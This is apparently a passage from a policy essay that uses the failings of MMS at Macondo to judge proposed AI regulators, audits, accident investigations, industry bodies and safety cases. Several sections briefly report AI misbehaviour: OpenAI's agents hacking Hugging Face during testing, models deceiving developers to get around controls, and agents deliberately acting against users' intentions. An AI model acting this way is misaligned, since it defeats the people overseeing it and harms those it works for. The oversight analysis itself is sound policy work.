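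The next test is whether an overseer has the expertise and time to check what companies tell it. The official who approved the deep plug had to take BP's word about the lockdown sleeve, and the district had one drilling engineer for several hundred permits a year. This test can conflict with the previous one, because the people who know most about a dangerous technology usually work for the companies that use it.

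An overseer also needs control over late changes. BP made its last submission to MMS on April 16, but the rig did not receive the final abandonment procedure until April 20. In 2012, the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended that regulators identify the most safety-critical points in building and abandoning a well and require operators to get their explicit approval at each one. At Macondo, the removal of the mud would have been an obvious point to require approval.

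The fourth test is whether the overseer has the power to stop work. MMS had that power and used it on March 10, but its staff stayed silent about risks that no rule mentioned. Courts can also limit this power. When the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling after the blowout, a federal court blocked the order as too broad, and the department had to issue a narrower one. An overseer passes only if its orders can survive a legal challenge and its staff can give them without fearing for their jobs.

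The last question is whether a regulator can compel companies to hand over facts, and whether it can publish them. BP did not have to show MMS the failed tests of its foamed cement, and Bartlit's investigators could not force anyone to testify. Publication matters because other companies may be about to make the same mistake. Transocean had a near miss in the North Sea four months before the blowout and wrote down the lessons, but no regulator made sure that they reached the Gulf.

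## Would the proposed government regulators of AI avoid the same failings?

The United States has no law written to let an agency stop a dangerous AI model. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create one. Each would correct some of the failings found at MMS, but all three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.

The Commerce Department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests frontier models with the labs' consent. The FRONTIER Act, from the House Democrat Lori Trahan, would rely on private organizations to check the labs and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a lab could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and a Republican,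 would put government evaluators inside the labs and hold models to government standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judged SAFE the strongest. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table covers California and New York, along with the main British and European bodies.

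| Body or law | Where the overseer sits | Can it stop a model? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | No | Labs take part voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | Labs take part voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, and can fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
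| California's law | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | No. Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Labs report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's law | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027, labs report serious incidents within 72 hours |
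| FRONTIER Act | US Commerce Department | Yes | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | US Commerce Department | Yes, by refusing approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | US Commerce Department | Yes | Proposed. Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

### Is Commerce another MMS?

The Commerce Department helps American companies grow and export. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce would also decide whether to block an American company's best product. Similarly, MMS both leased the seabed and regulated the drilling.

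Commerce has less money at stake than MMS did with its offshore royalties. It earns nothing when a lab releases a model, and Congress sets CAISI's budget. But the government has acquired some financial interests in the industry. In August 2025 Commerce took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. That month the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licenses from Commerce. A rule that slowed the training of frontier models would probably reduce demand for chips.

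The conflict at Commerce could also be worse than the one at MMS in another respect. Carrigan's defense of MMS relied partly on the distance between its revenue staff and its offshore staff. Distance would not help at Commerce, because one person would be responsible for both promoting the industry and blocking its models.

Commerce has shown that it will stop a model. In 2026 it used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, which called the method awkward. Suspending two leading models for weeks was a much bigger step than MMS's refusal to postpone a blowout preventer test. But a model that could help foreign hackers is a fairly easy case for a department that controls exports. Commerce might find it harder to stop a model that its developer could not control if a Chinese company were about to release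 something similar.

Lawmakers could separate the two jobs in several ways. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation under which CAISI's director would report directly to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet official. The offshore safety bureau gained similar access after MMS was broken up, and Walter Cruickshank, a veteran offshore regulator, valued it. But if CAISI's director reported to the Secretary of Commerce, warnings would still go to the person in charge of promoting the industry.

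Another department could regulate AI. A bipartisan House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI. Neither department exists to promote business, though the Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and have their own uses for AI.

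A new agency would more clearly separate regulating AI from promoting it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors, and created a separate regulator. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a plan for permanent federal oversight of AI within 360 days, and the plan could recommend a new agency. But a new agency would need time to hire staff and earn the labs' cooperation, and CAISI already has some staff and some cooperation from the labs.

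If the regulator stays in Commerce, Congress could at least write its independence into law, as it never did for offshore safety. The law could give the regulator its own budget, give its director a fixed term, and let the director publish a finding before the Secretary acted on it. A Secretary who wanted to release a model against the regulator's advice would then have to do so openly. The fixed term might offer only limited protection, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop the president from firing agency heads.

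### The government as customer and rival

Moving the regulator out of Commerce would not remove the government's other reasons for wanting faster progress in AI, one of which is that it buys the technology. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). That is little money for the labs, but a military that relies on their models has a reason to object when a regulator delays the next one.

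Rivalry with China may matter more. OpenAI's plan opens with the argument that the countries that harness AI will shape the world's economy and security. In an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) noted that this framing makes the leading labs "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". Officials who see a lab as a partner in a national contest may find it hard to order a delay, even if the lab pays them nothing and they never expect to work there.

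Political support for regulation can also change quickly. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the Trump administration dismissed national security concerns about AI for months, then changed its approach when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Political support for offshore regulation rose and fell similarly. A frontier AI regulator created during a period of alarm would have to keep its staff and powers after the alarm faded.

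Britain and the European Union have the same conflict. The UK institute belongs to a department that is also trying to attract AI investment, and the EU AI Office must both encourage AI development in Europe and enforce the law. New York's choice looks better on this point because its Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers and has no duty to promote AI. California gave the work to its attorney general and its emergency office, which do not promote AI either, though the state's budget depends heavily on income tax from people in the technology industry.

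### Enough people who understand the models

CAISI is small for the work Congress might give it. It receives $15 million a year, and an earlier draft of Trahan's bill would have authorized $100 million and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). At its current rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours and $100 million in about 17 and a half hours.

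CAISI has still produced rigorous evaluations and earned credibility with the labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The federation put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's and called its funding precarious. Khan thought computing would not be the main expense, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The difficulty is paying experts whom the labs also want to hire and building secure facilities for tests that involve classified information.

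An AI regulator would oversee few companies, which would give it a large advantage over MMS, whose few engineers had far too many permits to review. Khan counted roughly five frontier labs, so even a modest staff could assign several people to each and let them learn how it works. Khan questioned OpenAI's proposal to have CAISI certify private assessors because government staff could examine so few labs directly. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do this, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations.

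Evaluators who spend every day inside a lab may come to think like its staff, and may hope to work there. Khan thought some movement between the labs and the regulator was almost unavoidable, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, and wanted rules to limit the damage. The regulator's staff would stay out of decisions about former employers and wait before taking a job with a company they had overseen. OpenAI's plan encourages hiring from the industry but does not include such rules.

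The labs could influence a regulator through its tests as well as its staff. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs, using data they provide, to develop ways of measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. The American Petroleum Institute similarly influenced MMS's rules. Khan accepted that CAISI needs the labs' help, but argued that it should publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over them. Otherwise, the labs would largely decide what counts as dangerous, even if the law were neutral.

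### Changes after the review

An AI regulator that examined a model only once could miss late changes, as MMS did at Macondo. After the test, a lab can retrain the model, give it new tools or weaken its safeguards, and it may release several versions in a year.

OpenAI's plan would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but these would be hard to choose. If they were too high, a lab could change a model a great deal in small steps, much as BP's engineers did with the abandonment plan. If they were too low, minor updates would take up most of the regulator's time.

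Checking a model just before release may also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which the pre-release approval required by MONITOR would not have covered. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before a lab used it internally, and being in the building might let them notice trouble between tests. They would still need the authority and confidence to act, since OpenAI's own on-call staff noticed a warning sign and let the test continue.

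SAFE would also regulate more than individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into building new models, and require labs to keep a set level of human oversight. They think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. At Macondo, this would have been like regulating how BP could change its plans, as well as approving each plan.

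California's law does less to control changes to a lab's safety framework. A large lab that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore weaken a protection, release a model under the revised framework and explain the change several weeks later. The public would learn of the change, as it never would have at Macondo, but too late to object before the release.

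### Grounds for stopping a model

The usefulness of a power to stop work depends on the conditions for using it. In October 2026 Politico published details of a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June.

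The word "imminent" would make this power hard to use in time. When MMS approved the deep cement plug on April 16, 2010, the crew had not yet pumped the cement, and a blowout was not imminent. By the time oil and gas were entering the well on April 20, no office in New Orleans could have intervened. An AI regulator would often face the same problem, because a test may show that a model can cause a disaster without showing that anyone is about to use it to cause one. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might even make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

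There are good reasons to limit the power, though. An administration could use a vaguely defined power to punish a lab it disliked or help a competitor. Clear conditions would also help an order survive in court, which the first offshore drilling ban after Macondo did not. SAFE's sponsors describe their emergency power as "targeted" and meant for "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But SAFE is broader than Anthropic's test, because it would also let the Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous without waiting for an emergency.

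SAFE's delay is a more serious weakness. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 in about four months. During the delay, the government would have its emergency power but not the standards and routine testing that would help it decide when to use that power.

Supporters and critics disagreed over how strong the original July version of the FRONTIER Act was. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that it left developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, said it included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Both could be right if the bill let the government step in after finding a danger but did not require approval before release. The revised version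 also includes a power to block dangerous models.

The state laws depend on fines. A $1 million penalty is less than 11 minutes of OpenAI's revenue, so it would hardly affect the decision to release a model, though a lab might worry more about the publicity.

### When the review is late

A regulator that can delay a release needs a deadline, or companies could wait indefinitely for an answer. The law then has to specify what happens if the review is unfinished at the deadline.

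OpenAI's June plan favors the developer. Once CAISI had the staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a period set by law. It could recommend protections but not block the release. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, equipment or anything else, the lab could release the model without penalty. The lab would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and it could still face legal claims if the model caused severe harm.

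Khan called this the weakest point in the plan for preventing a catastrophe. A lab that disagreed with CAISI could go ahead anyway, and neither publicity nor a later lawsuit would undo the damage. The deadline would also mean that the rule protected the public least when the regulator was busiest. Khan suggested giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

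An example shows how quickly a backlog could form. Suppose the regulator has two teams, each review takes one team 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five labs submit models at 15-day intervals, a team is always free and each review finishes within 30 days of submission. If all five submit on the same day, the teams finish two reviews on day 30, two on day 60 and the last on day 90. Under OpenAI's rule, three of the five labs could release their models before the regulator had finished reviewing them. Doubling the number of teams would still leave one review unfinished at the deadline. A single 45-day extension would give the original two teams enough time to finish all five.

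Labs have reason to submit models at about the same time, because each wants to respond to its rivals' releases. They could also exploit the regulator's deadline by sending incomplete documents or answering questions slowly. A law could reduce this problem by starting the clock only when the regulator has everything it needs, and stopping it while a lab prepares an answer.

Without OpenAI's rule, an agency could block a model by doing nothing, which would leave companies no decision to challenge in court, and Congress could halt releases by cutting the agency's budget without voting to ban them. Khan acknowledged that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and a release was a legitimate aim. But an extension with a fixed limit also forces the regulator to decide eventually, and it puts less of the burden of a staff shortage on the public.

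Under US drug law, the effect of a missed deadline depends on the risk. A company can begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after notifying the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. It cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its target date. An AI law could make a similar distinction by letting a lab give a few vetted customers access to a model while the review continues. It could be stricter about models whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot take those back.

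Deadlines also caused problems for the offshore regulator. Before Macondo, federal law gave MMS 30 days to decide on a company's exploration plan, which left little time for an environmental review. In May 2010 the Obama administration asked Congress to extend this to 90 days. But more time would not have helped with the deep plug, which MMS approved almost at once. Regulators can meet every deadline by approving things they don't understand, so the law should also require them to record what they checked.

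### Getting the facts and publishing them

AI laws are beginning to close disclosure gaps like the one that kept BP's cement tests from MMS, but they still let the labs decide much of what to disclose. Khan pointed out that under OpenAI's plan a lab would write its own safety framework and its own report, then decide what to remove to protect security or trade secrets. An annual audit would check whether the lab had followed the framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan wanted labs to file a full version with the regulator in confidence, so that someone outside the company could judge what was being withheld from the public.

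The definition of an incident may matter just as much. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require a report only after actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while the June draft of Trahan's bill did not make harm a condition. The draft was therefore better suited to near misses like Transocean's in the North Sea. But the state laws cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and the draft did not.

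A broad definition of a reportable incident can produce so many reports that nobody reads them, and disputes over the definition can delay the whole reporting system. Khan noted that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents the law covered.

California treats incident reports as confidential. Starting in 2027, its emergency office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Confidentiality protects secrets that an attacker might use, but a warning from the North Sea would have reached the Macondo crew too late if it had taken a year. An AI regulator would need a quick way to alert other labs to a fault, even if it told the public later.

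### Should labs need approval before release?

The pressure for binding rules comes mainly from people who don't trust the labs to set their own. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose. Approval before release is the strictest such rule. Its advantage is that the review happens before the public is exposed to a new model, when the lab can still fix it cheaply.

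One objection is that nobody yet knows how to decide whether a model is safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, argued against simply paying CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist. Without them, a regulator might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence, or refuse a safe one for lack of proof. This is a good reason to be modest about what approval means, but a weaker one for letting labs release models without approval, since labs don't have adequate tests either and have more to gain from a favorable result.

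Rules may also fall behind the technology, as MMS's did. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to Capitol Releases. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as requiring a lab to keep its models secure, and making them more specific as knowledge improves. Broad principles last longer than detailed rules and make it harder for a company to comply only on paper.

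But a regulator needs good judgment to apply principles. MMS approved BP's deep plug under the principle that an alternative had to be at least as safe as the normal rule, but it lacked the expertise to judge whether the plug was. Schuett and colleagues anticipated this problem and called for close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise.

Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a long review more easily than a new one. Khan compared the proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is ready to compete with the leaders. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. The June draft of Trahan's bill applied only to developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This protects most startups, but a small company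 can also build a dangerous model. A limit based on what a model can do would be safer, and the government could pay for small companies' reviews.

The cost of waiting is harder to dismiss. Using the earlier estimate of $34 million for a day's delay at OpenAI, a 30-day review would cost the company about $1 billion. If the worst plausible accident cost $65 billion, as Macondo cost BP, the review would need to reduce the chance of that accident by:

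$1.02 billion ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.016, or about 1 in 64

Few people would expect every release to carry that much avoidable risk. For an accident costing $1 trillion, the figure falls to about 1 in 980, which is easier to believe for a model that can break into well-protected computer systems. The case for requiring approval is therefore much stronger for the most dangerous models than for ordinary updates.

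The $1 billion may also overstate the cost to society. Much of what a lab loses by waiting goes to its rivals, so if all labs faced the same review, each would lose fewer customers. The public would still go a month without the benefits of a better model, including any help defenders would get in finding security flaws. Labs outside the United States might not have to wait, and no federal regulator, including the Commerce Department, could change that alone.

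## Can outside auditors, investigators or the industry itself do the job?

Until Congress creates a frontier AI regulator, private auditors, independent accident investigators and the industry itself could fill some of the gap in oversight. Labs could also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The five tests drawn from the failings of MMS apply to all of these: whether the overseer is free of any gain from the work, has expertise, controls late changes, can stop work, and can compel disclosure and publish the facts.

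### Private auditors

Publicly traded companies must let outside accountants check their books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for frontier labs. Auditors would check a lab's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

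The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and the way its managers make safety decisions. BP's history shows why that scope matters. After an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, an outside panel recommended that BP appoint an independent expert to monitor its reforms. The expert monitored refineries and senior management, but not drilling in the Gulf. The expert reported that BP's US refineries had met nearly all their targets for 2009, though much work remained, according to the National Commission's *Lessons Learned* (2011).

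Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the lab. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading labs aim for this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the lab, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

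An auditor might examine a model's internals, interview staff, and read records of how the lab trained the model, divided its computing power and made decisions. These records could show whether managers had moved a release date or refused a request for more testing. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents, at the lab and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

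An audit can go out of date within days if the lab changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Under that rule, an auditor's approval of BP's April 14 abandonment plan would have lapsed the next day, when BP decided to remove the mud before setting the cement plug, but the lapse would not have stopped the crew.

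Deciding who should pay is harder. If a lab hires its own auditor, it may drop one that finds too many problems. This could be a bigger problem than in accounting because there are only about five frontier labs. An audit firm that earned the same amount from each would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a lab. People leaving a lab would have to wait before auditing one. Standard contracts would stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. One possibility is for labs to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors, so that no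 lab could dismiss its own.

METR takes no payment from labs for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, almost five times CAISI's annual budget. But even an auditor with its own funding needs a lab's permission. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could make gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, dangerous by retraining it. METR made 17 recommendations, but it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

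In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Clear rules about talking to employees could be especially useful after the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR. But the program is a voluntary pilot. Staff from all the assessors except Goodfire contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. They know the work well, but their organizations would benefit if audits became common.

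OpenAI has also supported two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help, though a competent reviewer can still miss the danger. In March 2010, at Transocean's request, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon and found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". The well blew out five weeks later. The survey did contain a warning, since 46 percent of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. But the reviewers could not have examined the abandonment plan, because BP had not written it yet.

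### Accident investigators

Congress did not give the National Commission the power to compel testimony or documents. The Chief Counsel's team wrote that this had not "meaningfully" hindered its work, because nearly all the companies and witnesses cooperated. That may be too generous, because Halliburton had not supplied a corrected version of its disputed cement simulation, and Judge Barbier later found that the company had destroyed computer simulations.

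The team proposed a permanent investigator for future offshore accidents. It would have expert staff, experience, a clear mandate and the power to compel evidence, and it would focus on facts instead of legal blame. The team suggested the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, as a possible model. The NTSB does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize the government's aviation regulator without judging its own work. However, it cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

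Even a permanent investigator can lose years to disputes over its authority. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) also investigated Macondo. The law that created it covers accidental releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean resisted the CSB's subpoenas by arguing that a floating rig was not stationary. The CSB won, but the dispute lasted until an appeals court ruled in 2014. A law creating an AI investigator would need to state clearly that it covered models still in training or testing, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

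After that break-in, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The table lists the terms of their work, as given in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

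| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days |
| Dates covered | June 26 to July 13. OpenAI chose the dates, which left out related activity in May and after July 13 |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behavior. The safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope |
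| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not run the main model involved |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information |

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and said OpenAI had been very forthcoming. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data, which changed their account substantially. METR also wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

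But METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relationships with labs and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. These concerns affected its judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions, although it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Its admission shows that refusing a fee does not make an investigator fully independent, because METR could still lose future access.

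Jackson and Ford accepted there could be good reasons for the limits, but objected that OpenAI had decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, also thought the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for outside investigations. So METR's praise for OpenAI's cooperation did not mean it endorsed leaving these decisions to the labs.

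METR had described a fuller investigation in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behavior, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how the models' behavior changed. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

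OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it made the most important piece of evidence unavailable. After Macondo, the government had a Norwegian engineering firm examine the blowout preventer. An AI investigator would need similar authority to order a lab to preserve a dangerous model and let experts study it in a secure facility.

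An investigator usually arrives too late to stop the accident it studies, but it can help prevent the next one. In AI, it would not have to wait for a disaster, because there are already incidents to study. In May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Bodies run by the industry

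In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. That December, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission studied INPO closely and took it as a model for offshore drilling.

As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other nuclear companies for a single inspection. They spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two reviewing their findings. The ten working days on site amounted to about 200 person-days. The three investigators at OpenAI put in 18 person-days, and they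 were investigating an actual attack rather than making a routine visit.

Each year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged safer plants less. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight.

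INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it did not have MMS's trouble attracting experts. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 U.S. reactors. Frontier labs could easily afford a similar body.

INPO's best-known success also shows how much it relied on the government. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant kept running until the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several executives lost their jobs. In the more than two years between INPO's first reports and the shutdown, a frontier lab would have replaced its best model several times.

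The National Commission thought INPO had helped make nuclear power safer. The industry had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, for example. But government oversight also changed after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO also kept its grades secret from the public, though it alerted the regulator to serious problems.

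The National Commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute. The institute was the industry's main lobbyist and regularly opposed new safety rules. One industry representative told the Commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level nearly every company could already meet.

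The industry responded in 2011 by setting up the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute. The center collects safety data, shares good practices and accredits the outside firms that audit its members. This work is useful, but the center lacks the separation from lobbying that the National Commission considered essential. It also doesn't carry out its own graded inspections, as INPO does.

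The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum supports research, publishes guidance on safety practices, and helps its members share information about threats and flaws in their models. It does some of what INPO does to spread good practice, but because it does not inspect or grade its members, it has little means of putting pressure on a careless one.

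The forum's members have some of the same reasons to cooperate as the nuclear utilities did. A disaster at one lab could turn the public against all of them, and there are few enough chief executives to meet in private, as the utilities' do at INPO. But labs compete for customers much more directly than the utilities did, and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect a new model. Using permanent inspectors instead could reduce this problem. The National Commission expected oil companies to have similar worries about trade secrets and antitrust law. It also noted that nuclear utilities had mostly kept to themselves before Three Mile Island, so an industry can learn to cooperate after a serious enough accident.

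The National Commission said that such a body should supplement government regulation, not replace it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Four years later, during the financial crisis, the agency's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Safety cases

Britain made safety cases central to its regulation of offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, a company must identify what could go wrong on its own installation and explain how it will control the danger. The document often runs to several hundred pages and covers subjects such as safety equipment, staff training, contractors, emergencies and design changes. The regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

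The National Commission wanted American regulators to adopt a similar approach because fixed rules could not anticipate the risks of every well. A good safety case might have helped at Macondo, where nobody listed all the risks to the cement in one place. It would also have required BP to include its contractors in a single plan.

The Commission pointed out that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. But the death rate over a few years is a poor measure of the risk of a rare blowout. Europe and the United States also differed in other ways besides their use of safety cases. And Transocean's near miss of December 2009, which closely resembled the Macondo blowout, happened in British waters.

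The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* called the British approach essentially self-regulation. The company writes the plan and is largely responsible for carrying it out, while overworked officials examine it and make occasional visits. The center doubted that American regulators could do better with 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities. It also objected that British safety cases were confidential, so the public could not check them.

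The center cited a review in which British regulators inspected 100 offshore installations and found equipment in poor condition at more than half of them. Ventilation systems meant to keep toxic and flammable gas away from workers failed 64 percent of their tests. Many installations used generic safety standards instead of ones written for their own equipment, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety case.

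These failings are serious, but the regulator found them, which is more than self-regulation would normally provide. The National Commission wanted both safety cases and stronger fixed rules. The center preferred to require the best available safety equipment, publish companies' plans and take offenders to court. Regulators could do all of this and still require safety cases.

OpenAI set out guidelines for AI safety cases in September 2026, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because more capable models may behave in new and complex ways. This is a real difficulty, because nobody can calculate how a new model will behave the way engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel pipe will withstand.

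In November, alongside its new reviews, OpenAI introduced safety cases, whose main requirements change at each stage of a model's development. During research, OpenAI has to contain the model, so frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can halt a run's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then monitors it closely. Before release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse and misbehavior on a large scale.

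OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough, while a British oil company has to persuade a regulator.

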